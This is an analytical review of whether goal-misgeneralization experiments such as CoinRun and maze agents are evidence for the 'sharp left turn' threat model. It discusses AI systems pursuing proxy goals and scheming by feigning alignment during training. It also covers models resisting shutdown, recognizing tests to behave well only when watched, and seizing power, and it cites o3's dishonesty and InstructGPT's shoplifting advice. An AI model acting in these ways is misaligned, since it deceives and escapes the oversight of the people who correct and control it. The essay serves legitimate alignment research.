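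Thorstad's point about wider training is serious, and CoinRun gives it some support, because adding a few levels with a moved coin made the failure much rarer. GPT-4o's answer is much weaker evidence, because it shows that the model knows what the game rewards, which the deceptive system in Shah and colleagues' first case would also know. Soares makes a similar point about AIs that answer moral questions well. He writes that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness.

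The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* called the evidence on this question mixed. Generalization problems have typically declined as systems received more feedback or more varied examples, but a more capable system might misgeneralize in ways that a weaker one cannot, such as learning to behave well only when someone is watching. The report compares this to a dog that is told off for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only while its owner is at home. The CoinRun agent couldn't have learned a rule like that, because nothing on its screen showed whether it was being watched. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved in training, which gives some evidence about the effect of variety but not about what a more capable agent would have learned from the same levels.

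## The view that the results lack the rise in capability that defines the turn

None of the agents in these experiments gained new abilities between training and testing. The CoinRun agent, for example, just stayed good at running and jumping. This is the main reason to reject the comparison with the sharp left turn, because Soares predicts that an AI will gain abilities far beyond its training and that its alignment will fail as it gains them.

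### Keeping a skill and gaining one

A policy with fixed weights responds to the same screen with the same probabilities for each move. Moving the coin changes which screens the agent sees, and therefore what it does, but doesn't add to its abilities. The test levels don't require more skill either. The same kind of program generates the platforms, enemies and mazes as in training, and in Keys and Chests Langosco and colleagues only reversed the ratio of keys to chests. The only new thing a moved coin might require is going back for it, and the agent usually kept moving right.

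The shifts that Langosco and colleagues compare in their slides either take skill away, as a change in image contrast does, or leave it unchanged, as moving the coin does. Their paper also lists three ways a policy that has learned to solve a maze might respond to a change: it might reach the goal in its new location, go skilfully to the old one, or get stuck. These cases are adequate for studying goal misgeneralization, but a sharp left turn requires a fourth, in which the policy starts solving problems it couldn't solve before.

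A commenter on *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* made a related complaint, that the examples Shah's group collected looked like failures of capability, not alignment. In one of them, the commenter wrote, the environment suddenly changes and the AI has no way to learn from the change, "so of course it fails". The group's companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, answers that even a system that never stops learning has to act on what it has learned so far, so it is in a kind of test whenever it acts. That seems right as a defence of goal misgeneralization, since an agent can do harm before the next correction arrives. But fixed weights still weaken the comparison with the sharp left turn, because an agent that can't learn has little chance of becoming more capable.

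In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes illustrates a real gain in capability with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. He attributes this kind of progress to generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and accumulating the results so that later ideas build on earlier ones. On his reading of Soares and Yudkowsky, humans do all three and chimps don't, which is how humans came to invent biology and nuclear weapons from scratch.

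During the test, the CoinRun agent makes moves but doesn't try out alternatives, keep the better ones or build on them. Something similar happens in training, but it depends on the game's reward to tell good moves from bad ones, and it stops when training ends. Byrnes points out that any particular video game can supply this kind of perfect outside judgement. He is more concerned about AIs that can judge their own ideas in fields like economics or military strategy, where no such outside judgement is available.

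*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), the post in which Krakovna's group sets out the numbered claims, gives a longer list of ways capabilities might come to generalize far. Most involve an AI doing useful thinking outside the training process. It might write notes to itself, or have a memory in which knowledge builds up until it passes some critical point. Training might find a general method of learning that replaces many narrow tricks. Or some input might show the AI how to reason step by step, so that it can do much more with the same amount of computation.

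A small feedforward network that sees one frame at a time has almost no room for any of these. It has no memory, and it does the same amount of computation on every frame. It also has no other domain to master, because its environment is a single game. The absence of a jump would be some evidence against the sharp left turn if the experiment could have produced one. The CoinRun test could not have, so the absence of a jump there is not evidence for either side.

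### The experiments against each claim

The table sets what each of the five claims requires beside what happened in the games.

| Claim | What it requires | What happened in the games |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities generalize far | The AI does impressive things in many domains without training for them | Each agent played new levels of the game it had trained on |
| 1a (optional). All domains at once | Abilities in different domains generalize together | Each agent had only one domain |
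| 1b (optional). A discrete transition | Capabilities generalize in a jump | Nothing in the test could raise the agent's skill |
| 2. Alignment techniques stop working | A technique works, then fails as the AI becomes more capable | Training had not separated the two goals, and capability did not rise |
| 3. Humans can't intervene | People fail to notice, or can't fix the problem in time | The researchers caused the failure and knew how to reduce it |

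Claim 1 is the closest match. The agent could get through levels with a moved coin competently even though nobody had tuned it for them, which is a modest kind of generalization. But Soares is thinking of an AI that masters domains like physics and bioengineering without explicit training for its most impressive feats, and a CoinRun level with a moved coin is hardly a new domain in that sense.

The experiments are weak evidence against claim 3. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. The repair was easy, but they already knew what to repair.

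### Why the missing jump is not decisive

Someone who expects a sharp left turn doesn't have to expect a sudden one, since claims 1a and 1b are optional. Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, and suggests it might take a couple of years. If he is right, an experiment could lack a jump in capability and still be a fair model of the turn.

A gradual rise in capability would also give people a chance to repair their methods along the way. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post that reassesses Yudkowsky's arguments, says that the alignment techniques developers applied to GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because each set of techniques only has to handle the step to the next model. The post adds that Yudkowsky expected many problems to appear after a "sharp capabilities gain", and that no such gain had happened yet, even though AI companies were already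 using their models heavily for research.

One commenter argued that it was unsurprising that this research hadn't produced a sharp turn, because humans were still closely involved and the models couldn't yet evaluate their own work over long periods. The commenter also doubted that developers were handling even the small steps as well as the post implied, citing the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model as an example.

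Both sides of this exchange are arguing about a series of models, each more capable than the last. Such a series is the right kind of evidence for claim 2, whichever side interprets it correctly. The CoinRun test involves one finished agent at one level of skill, so it includes no rise in capability, sudden or gradual.

### Alignment that worked and then failed

The lack of a before and after is a bigger problem for claim 2 than for claim 1b, because alignment properties must hold before the turn can break them. In the Alignment Forum's definition of the turn, the alignment properties that fail are those "that held at earlier stages". In a follow-up to his original post, Soares likewise describes the turn as likely to break "existing alignment properties".

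In Soares's story, the OpenMind team trained its systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, and the training appeared to work. The systems allowed the removal, which gave the team at least some evidence of the property it wanted, since a system that resisted would have behaved differently. The CoinRun researchers had no such evidence before they moved the coin, because an agent seeking the coin would have behaved the same way as one heading for the end of the level.

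The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained probably also had very little coin-seeking to lose, since it collected coins that had been moved only slightly more often than a crude policy that ignored them. Training had apparently never given it the intended goal, so it is misleading to say that its alignment "broke" in the test.

Supporters of the comparison can reasonably reply that Soares also describes alignment that was never deep. He writes that the turn will show an AI's alignment properties to have been "shallow" all along, and in his main example apes never had genetic fitness as a goal, just as the CoinRun agent never had the coin as one. If the apes' behaviour counts as alignment that held for a while, so does the behaviour of an agent that reliably reached the coin because the coin was always at the end of the level.

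This reply answers only about half of the objection. In the evolution story, humans' own new abilities exposed the shallowness, because only an intelligent animal can invent and make condoms. In CoinRun the researchers exposed it, and the agent was no more capable than before. Shah and colleagues give a closer example, in which an agent's growing skill at chopping down trees itself causes the problem.

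The best candidates for a test of claim 2 were the agents trained with some coins in random places. Varying the training levels is an alignment technique, and it had visibly worked on these agents. If someone had then made them much more capable and they had stopped going for the coin, that would have been a small-scale example of the sharp left turn. But Langosco and colleagues were studying how much variety it takes to prevent the failure, and did not go on to make these agents more capable.

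The experiments may still bear on a broader worry. In a later review of the post with the numbered claims, one of its authors compared the sharp left turn with a more widely shared account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That account includes claims 1 and 3 but neither optional claim, and probably needs only a weak version of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail in some way to carry over to more powerful systems. For example, tools for inspecting a network might miss deceptive reasoning. Someone who holds this view can take CoinRun as a warning about wrong goals without believing that it resembles a sharp left turn.

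### How training could replace an AI's goals

A reviewer of Soares's post on LessWrong, an online forum, was frustrated that so many people take the sharp left turn to be just the observation that capabilities generalize better than alignment. On the reviewer's account, it is a claim about a particular process inside training, which goes roughly like this:

1. Early in training, the network is a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb. Together they more or less pursue some goals, and these may look fine to the designers.
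2. Training pushes hard toward better performance. Some parts of the collection are better than others at achieving goals over the long term, so training strengthens them.
3. The network as a whole becomes more like a single coherent agent. This could happen bit by bit, or fairly suddenly, as in *grokking*, where a network that has long relied on memorized answers switches to a general solution.
4. The coherent agent's goals need not match those of the loose collection. It holds its goals in a different form, and training favours it because it performs better, without favouring the version that keeps the old goals.

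If this is right, the designers' earlier success is little evidence about the later system, because they aligned the loose collection and training then replaced it with something else. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* raises the possibility, which it labels speculative, that nobody would see the replacement coming. An agent with different goals might build up slowly while something that looks aligned still produces most of the output, and tools for inspecting the network might not distinguish the agent from noise.

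The account is a sketch, and the reviewer admits they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well. One step needs more argument. The new agent has to do at least as well in training as the old collection did. So either pursuing its goals earns a high reward in training, as pursuing a proxy goal does, or its goals give it a reason to act as though it had the intended ones. The second requires the agent to understand quite a lot about its own situation, and no CoinRun agent does.

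On a competing account of claim 2, the AI keeps the goals it always had. Doing what people want was never the best way to achieve those goals, and this starts to matter once the AI is capable enough to find better ways. Soares's evolution analogy fits this account more naturally than the one in which new goals replace the old, since humans still like food and sex. CoinRun fits it more naturally too, since the agent kept heading right after the coin moved. On the replacement account, the important event would happen during training, before anyone moved the coin.

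The published results don't show whether any such event took place. The appendix to the paper by Langosco and colleagues plots the agents' average reward during training, but reward on ordinary CoinRun levels would rise in the same way whether the network was learning to reach the coin, learning to reach the end of the level, or switching from one to the other. The plot for Keys and Chests is a bit more informative because it includes the test levels, where the reward is much lower than on the training levels. But a low reward early in training could mean that the agent was still bad at mazes. Detecting a replacement would require checking what the agent pursued at several stages of training, but the paper describes only the goals of finished agents.

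### Good and bad behaviour before the turn

Soares expects AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and he expects this to create "a false sense of security". He anticipated the complaint that this makes his view impossible to refute. He replied that he was naming in advance some results that he would not count against it, so that he could point back to the post when people later asked him to change his mind. One was that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, which he considers "not much evidence either way".

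His reason is that he expects the pressure to resist shutdown to come from good planning, so a weak system can behave well without ever facing that pressure. By the same reasoning, OpenMind would have learned little from adding a thousand more games if its systems were still too weak at planning for the pressure to arise.

But if good behaviour in games is weak evidence, bad behaviour in games may be weak evidence too. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, raised the general problem in a talk in December 2025. He said that some people became much more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely under the name Sydney, and that they should have become less worried when later assistants didn't. He thinks some of them want to learn from the failures of alignment but not from its successes.

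In probability, your confidence in a hypothesis before a test has to equal the average of your confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely you think each result is. So if a failure would make you more confident that alignment will break at the turn, a success has to make you less confident.

But the two changes don't have to be the same size. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of failing some test if its alignment will later break, and a 1% chance if it won't. A failure multiplies the odds of a later break by 10, while a success multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them. Soares could therefore consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence and a failure as strong evidence, provided that a failure would be surprising if alignment holds up.

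CoinRun doesn't meet that condition very well. The researchers picked a setting in which they expected the failure, and someone who thinks the sharp left turn is a fantasy could have predicted the result almost as confidently as Soares. If, for example, the skeptic had given the failure a 70% chance and Soares had given it 80%, the result would multiply the odds in favor of Soares's view by only about 1.14. Anyone who counts the failure as evidence should, to be consistent, also give some weight to the success that followed when the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels.

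Carlsmith also objects to arguments that infer catastrophe from odd behaviour. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, such as labelling a subtly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus. This shows that they go wrong on some unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith argues that a case for catastrophe must also show that an AI will go wrong on the particular inputs that matter, and in the particular way that involves seizing power. A moved coin is an unfamiliar input on which an agent went wrong, so both of these steps still have to be argued separately.

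The best defence of CoinRun as evidence is that an agent's failures can show that training did not produce the intended goal, even though its good behaviour would fit both that goal and any other that has agreed with it so far. Running past a coin in plain view and continuing to jump at a wall is good evidence of this kind. The failure can therefore support Soares's premise that skilful behaviour leaves an AI's objective open, even if it has no bearing on his other premise, that growing capability will break whatever alignment there was. A sceptic can accept this and still point out that the second premise is what defines the turn.

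Successes, unlike failures, also become harder to trust as AIs improve, because a capable AI with the wrong goals has an obvious motive to look aligned but seldom has one to look misaligned. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observed that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment rely heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and thought this assumption was starting to become less reliable. These points support Soares's suspicion of good behaviour in strong systems, but they're no reason to discount the good behaviour of a small network playing CoinRun, which couldn't tell that it was being tested.

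## The view that the results show an ordinary ambiguity in the training data

A sceptic can also explain the CoinRun result without mentioning alignment. The reward fitted two goals equally well, so the agent could not have learned from its training which one its designers meant.

Machine learning researchers call this ambiguity underspecification, and Langosco and colleagues describe their CoinRun and maze results in these terms. They write that if the training algorithm's built-in tendencies don't match what the designers want, goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such environments, and designers may have to supply extra information.

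The same problem occurs in image classifiers. Shah and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin lesions that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. They also produced the failure in a language model, Gopher, without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns and a question about the value of each. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent with asking at least one question first. Few people would call Gopher's mistake a small-scale sharp left turn, and on the sceptic's view CoinRun is the same kind of mistake.

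People who see CoinRun as a small-scale version of the sharp left turn can accept nearly all of this, since Soares himself argues that good performance doesn't settle what an AI's objective is. They disagree with the sceptic about how hard the ambiguity is to remove. If a little more data usually removes it, wrong goals are a routine engineering problem.

### How much data the correction takes

The sceptic's best evidence is that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agents much better at pursuing it. Doing so in a larger share of levels improved them further.

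It is a bit surprising that 2% was enough, because running right would still have earned almost the full reward. Suppose an agent that runs right always survives to the end of the level and hits a randomly placed coin by accident half the time. It earns 10 on the ordinary levels and an average of 5 on the others, so it averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 overall, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. The one-half is an assumption, but it's close to the 55.5% that Armstrong and colleagues measured for their crude right-moving policy.

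So an agent with the wrong goal loses only 1% of the reward, but the entire loss comes from the levels where it misses the coin. It gets no reward on those levels, and training can make the moves that led past the coin less likely. These levels probably also take up more than 2% of the agent's experience, because a level ends only when the agent touches the coin, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. An agent that has run past the coin can spend the remaining steps jumping at the wall.

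Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. Their agent also ran to the end of the level when the coin had always been there in training. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by accident. When they instead spread the training coins evenly over the last 20% of the level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one.

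The maze results are less encouraging. During training, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The mouse did better with larger training regions when it was tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. This counts against the claim that any small correction is enough.

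One possible explanation is that when a few coins are placed fully at random, some are far from the end of the level, whereas cheese placed in a small region is never far from the corner. A mouse that went to the corner and then looked around would rarely lose much. By the same reasoning, though, Shah and colleagues' coins shouldn't have worked either, since they were never far from the end. The two groups used different games, networks and algorithms, so it is hard to say what made the difference. The sceptic is right that more varied data helps, but nobody could predict how much each game would need.

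### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains mathematically why a small share of corrective levels can fail. It divides levels into two kinds. On a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. On a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible result on the intended goal by more than some amount C. A level with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

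Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels only approximately. Suppose the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no bigger than ε, training may therefore stop at this policy. If a share β of the levels after training are distinguishing, the policy's average loss across those later levels can exceed β × C.

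On the same scale, the right-running agent in the CoinRun calculation loses 0.01, so training accurate only to within 0.01 could leave it running right. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't account for the tendencies that make a network more likely to learn one goal than another. The actual CoinRun agents did much better with 2% random levels than the theorem guarantees.

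The proposed alternative is to minimize the worst-case *regret*. Regret is the gap between what the policy earns on a level and what the best possible policy would earn there:

regret = best achievable reward − reward achieved

If an adversary always picks the levels with the highest regret, a mouse that ignores the cheese will keep getting levels where the cheese is away from the corner, and it will keep losing reward until it learns to go to the cheese. In the basic version of the setting, the policy can see the whole level, so some policy plays every level perfectly and has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any mix of levels, including any mix it meets later. A mouse that loses more than C by going to an empty corner can't meet this bound if ε is smaller than C.

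The adversary's search for high regret, and not just low reward, matters because some mazes have no route to the cheese. An adversary looking for low reward could keep picking those mazes, even though the mouse learns nothing from them. They have no regret, because nobody could have done better.

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds: a mouse with cheese usually in a corner, a mouse with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none at all. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and keys games until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game 1% was enough. The 2% that worked so well in CoinRun is therefore no general rule. (Langosco and colleagues didn't try any share between zero and 2%, so CoinRun's own threshold could be lower.)

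The regret-based methods usually did better. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and a more advanced one also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. The editing method did best when combined with an exact calculation of the highest achievable reward, and this combination was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level.

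That calculation is possible in a toy maze but rarely elsewhere. The more realistic estimate compares the agent's current score with the best score it has ever had on the level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, probably because the agent seldom scored well by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimate understated how much reward the agent was losing.

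The adversary also has to be able to reach a distinguishing level. When the training mix contained none, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create one. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming an ideal adversary that can choose any level.

The researchers suggest that the approach should improve as AI does, because a more capable AI adversary would be better at finding rare situations in which the trained agent goes wrong. If so, growing capability would help with alignment as well as threaten it. This is a reasonable hope, but the grid-world experiments didn't test it.

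### Counting the goals that fit

Sceptics have also used the 2% result against the counting argument, which is much more general. It holds that training will probably give an AI the wrong goal, because far more goals fit the training data than the one its designers want. Joe Carlsmith has made a version of it about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training so that it can gain power later. On his account, a schemer could have almost any goal, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific one.

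In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply to the counting argument with a parody. There are far more networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else than networks that fit it and generalize, so by the same reasoning trained networks should almost never generalize. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the other sums wrong, but networks trained this way do generalize to new sums, so training evidently doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data.

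A commenter on the essay brought up CoinRun, writing that randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of the levels fixed the problem and that it was "not a priori obvious that would work". The agent could have learned some bizarre rule that matched the few randomized levels and failed on new ones. Astronomically many such rules exist, but they are more complicated than going for the coin, and the agent didn't learn them.

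This is a good argument against treating the number of possible wrong goals as decisive. But the same explanation fits the original failure. When the coin was always at the end, the simplest rule that fitted the data was probably to run right. Once the coin was elsewhere in a few levels, the simplest rule left was probably to go for the coin. This is reassuring only if the intended goal is simple for the network to learn, as going for a coin that always looks the same presumably is. The commenter accepts that the simplest goal may not be the one we want.

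Another commenter objected that CoinRun leaves out the most important case, an AI capable of scheming. Any goal such an AI had would fit the training data, because the best way to serve the goal is to give the right answers until training is over. Moving the coins around wouldn't rule out such an AI, since it would still fetch them. The same commenter added that scheming is "way beyond the CoinRun RL policies", and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. The first commenter partly conceded and said they needed to think more about deceptive policies.

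That distinction seems right. The CoinRun fix provides evidence about agents that behave roughly the same during and after training, but very little about an agent that behaves well because it is in training.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the argument over counting to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the same circle. The puzzle has no single answer because "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

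Goals raise the same difficulty. In CoinRun, "go right", "go to the wall" and "go to the last platform" could count as three wrong goals or as one, so the proportion of goals that are wrong depends on how they are counted. A commenter on the post replied that friendly goals would occupy only a tiny part of almost any space of goals. The post's author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, but still thinks such arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train AI. Experiments like the CoinRun and maze series are useful here because they show what a real training process selects, at least for small networks.

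### Whether a correction lasts as capabilities grow

According to the sharp left turn hypothesis, even if more data fixes an agent's goal now, the fix will stop working when the system becomes much more capable. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that such fixes will mostly keep working. He lists eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. He doesn't expect any of these advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques.

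He does expect some problems. For example, giving a language model a way to look things up in a store of text would probably change which settings work best for training on human feedback. But he thinks ordinary engineering could deal with this, and notes that the researchers who made these advances weren't even trying to keep them compatible with alignment techniques. His main exception is any method that depends on the details of a network's internal structure, since a new design may need new tools.

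Pope reads the results this way because he thinks models get their values much more from their training data than from their architecture or optimizer. In his view, training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. CoinRun fits this view well, since agents with the same design went to the right or went for the coin depending on where the coins had been in training. This view also makes him more worried about AIs that refine their own training data. The resulting feedback loops could take an AI away from human values, though he thinks the risk is manageable.

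Pope presented his claim as a prediction and proposed testing it by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, applying both, and measuring whether the technique still works. His list of eleven advances somewhat favours his conclusion, because most of them are ways of training a similar kind of model more efficiently or more stably, such as spreading the work over many small processors. Soares is worried about a system that becomes capable enough to find new ways to pursue its goals. An alignment technique could easily keep working with a better optimizer and still fail on such a system.

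More recent evidence shows that earlier training can limit the effect of later correction. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, and tested which of two objects each agent chose. The agents kept preferences from the first stage even when the second object shared no features with the first. When the objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned much less about the second object's new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

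This suggests that random coins might work less well if they came late, after the agent had learned to run right. But in the training behind these findings, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so nothing in them penalized going for the old one. Moving the coin corrects the agent more directly, because the agent then loses reward by running right. Brown and Young's results are mainly a warning about later training that rewards a new goal without penalizing pursuit of the old one.

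Brown and Young's work also supports the sceptic in one respect. They built a simple model that represents what the agent values with a few numbers, and simulated how training would change those numbers. The model predicted the agents' choices quite accurately, including for types of training it had not been fitted to. If researchers can predict which goal an agent will learn, they can correct the training before the agent learns the wrong one. So far, such predictions have been shown to work only for coloured shapes in 8 by 8 mazes.

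### What a correction by data requires

Moving the coin worked because the researchers knew which features to separate and could easily build levels that separated them. In harder problems, people often don't know which features matter. Shah and colleagues point out that designers regularly leave out the relevant variety even in a fairly simple task like image classification. The skin-lesion system learned from rulers that happened to be in the photographs, though varying them would have been easy for anyone who had thought of it.

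Minimax regret reduces the need to know the proxy, since the adversary looks for high regret instead. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reduced that need in another way with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. ACE compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two guesses about what had been rewarded, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen guess, the agent turned back for coins. A cautious version, which had no human help and pursued both guesses equally, got 65.42% of the coins, about six percentage points more than the standard agent.

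ACE is proprietary, and the paper tests it on only this one game. It needed levels in which the coin had moved, though nobody had to say in advance that the coin's position mattered. Minimax regret also needs levels that distinguish the goals, as the runs without any showed. Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping every rule that fits the training data and asking a human whenever the rules disagree. The question can wait until the new situation arises, but a system that acts only when all its rules agree may be too cautious to be useful.

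The reward also has to be right in the new situations. In CoinRun it clearly was, because a coin is worth 10 wherever it is. Shah and colleagues describe a less clear case involving InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. They suspected that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had simply learned to give informative answers. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and one of InstructGPT's creators guessed that they rated such answers inconsistently. Adding more harmful questions to the training data would have fixed the problem only if the raters had consistently preferred a refusal.

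Some situations are also too dangerous to create. The clearest way to find out whether an AI would seize power is to give it a real chance to, which no sensible developer would do. Developers can simulate that chance, but an AI capable enough to be dangerous might recognize the simulation and behave well in it.

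## Whether a shift chosen by experimenters can stand in for one the agent causes

In CoinRun, the researchers exposed the agent's wrong goal by moving the coin, which the agent could not do itself. In the sharp left turn, the AI causes the shift itself by gaining new abilities. The value of the games as evidence therefore depends partly on whether it matters who causes the shift.

### Why someone had to move the coin

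Nothing an agent does on an ordinary CoinRun level reveals whether it is after the coin or the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a problem in inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. If the behaviour is the best possible under two goals that would call for different actions elsewhere, the goals are *experimentally unidentifiable*, and only an observation from elsewhere can separate them. (Some differences are beyond any experiment. Making the coin worth 20 points instead of 10, for example, wouldn't change which behaviour is best.)

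Before the CoinRun result, Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those goals differ. He suggested looking for a proxy that the agent pursues competently while doing badly on the true reward, which is almost exactly what the CoinRun and maze experiments found.

A designed shift makes it easier to identify what caused a failure. The researchers changed only the coin's position, so they could attribute the missed coins to that change and not to harder jumps or unfamiliar enemies. They also knew what the agent should have done. When a shift isn't designed, many things usually change at once, and people may disagree about the right behaviour.

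The CoinRun experiment does not measure how often such shifts happen unprompted. The chance of this kind of failure is the chance that a situation separating the two goals arises, multiplied by the chance that the agent pursues the proxy there. The researchers set the first probability to 1 by moving the coin, so the test provides evidence only about the second, and only for one game.

Shah and colleagues would like to see an estimate of what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change. Researchers would have to choose the features without first guessing which ones will cause trouble. Even then, the estimate would apply to changes that researchers make and wouldn't measure how often such changes occur in the world or are caused by the agent.

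### Shifts from outside and shifts the agent causes

In his review of the sharp left turn debate, Byrnes explains the difference with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them a brain that learns throughout life and innate drives such as aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, finds that it works, and leaves. When she comes back in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring video-game worlds while cooped up indoors.

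Other species have also sometimes behaved in ways that evolution didn't select for, usually because of an *exogenous* shift, meaning one from outside, such as a colder climate or the arrival of a new species. Occasionally the animals caused the shift, as when a burrowing species gradually changed the soil it lived in. But no other species has changed its own situation as fast or as drastically as humans have. Ice cream and hormonal birth control weren't available in ancient Africa, and they are now because people worked out how to make them.

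In the human case, then, the gain in capability and the shift were one process, because each invention gave people a new ability and also put them in a situation for which Ev had never tested their drives. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that can keep making discoveries, whose new competence would come "in lockstep" with new ideas and options. In CoinRun, the shift occurs without any gain in capability.

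On this account, moving the coin is like making the climate colder. That weakens the comparison with the sharp left turn, because many systems fail under shifts they didn't cause, including systems that will never become dangerous. Ev's wasps, which have no prospect of mastering physics, might also behave badly in a colder climate.

The CoinRun agent does cause some shift itself, but only during training. Langosco and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, updating the policy changes the data the agent learns from. An agent that dies at the first saw sees mostly the left side of levels, and it sees more of the rest as it improves. The agent coped with this shift because the reward kept correcting its play. But the coin was beside the wall on every level it learned to finish, so improving never put it in a situation where reaching the coin and reaching the wall required different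 actions.

Researchers who design a shift aim it at the gap between the proxy goal and the intended goal. This probably exaggerates the danger from exogenous shifts, which are not aimed, but shifts the agent causes may be aimed too. Byrnes observes that ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl all act on people's innate drives more directly than what came before. People made these things because they had the drives. Similarly, an agent that pursues a proxy goal and can reshape its surroundings would tend to reshape them in favour of the proxy, which could easily pull the proxy away from the intended goal. If so, researchers who look for situations where the two goals diverge are imitating something a capable agent might do unprompted.

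Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a system can benefit from changing its own situation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A content recommender, for example, can change its users' tastes or drive some of them away, so the users it serves later differ from those it served at first. In a toy model of such a system, strong meta-learners (systems that learn how to learn) improved their performance by causing these shifts. Adding meta-learning alone could bring out a previously hidden incentive to cause them. The CoinRun agent had no comparable influence over where the coin was.

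A shift the agent causes doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, and people disagree about whether the one humans caused was bad. Byrnes describes Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as arguing, in effect, that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't gone extinct and most still want children. He replies that there is no fact about whether Ev is pleased, because she is fictional and could have had any of several goals. He thinks she would be surprised either way, and that the people who build advanced AI might be similarly surprised.

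### Pope's objection that humans are separate training runs

Pope rejects the human example for a different reason, arguing that ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs". People learn throughout their lives, from rewards and from errors in predicting what they will sense, and someone born in 2000 did that learning among supermarkets and screens. Nobody learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. The two groups have much the same design but learned in different environments, so they unsurprisingly behave differently. On this view, human history gives no reason to expect AIs to misgeneralize severely between training and deployment.

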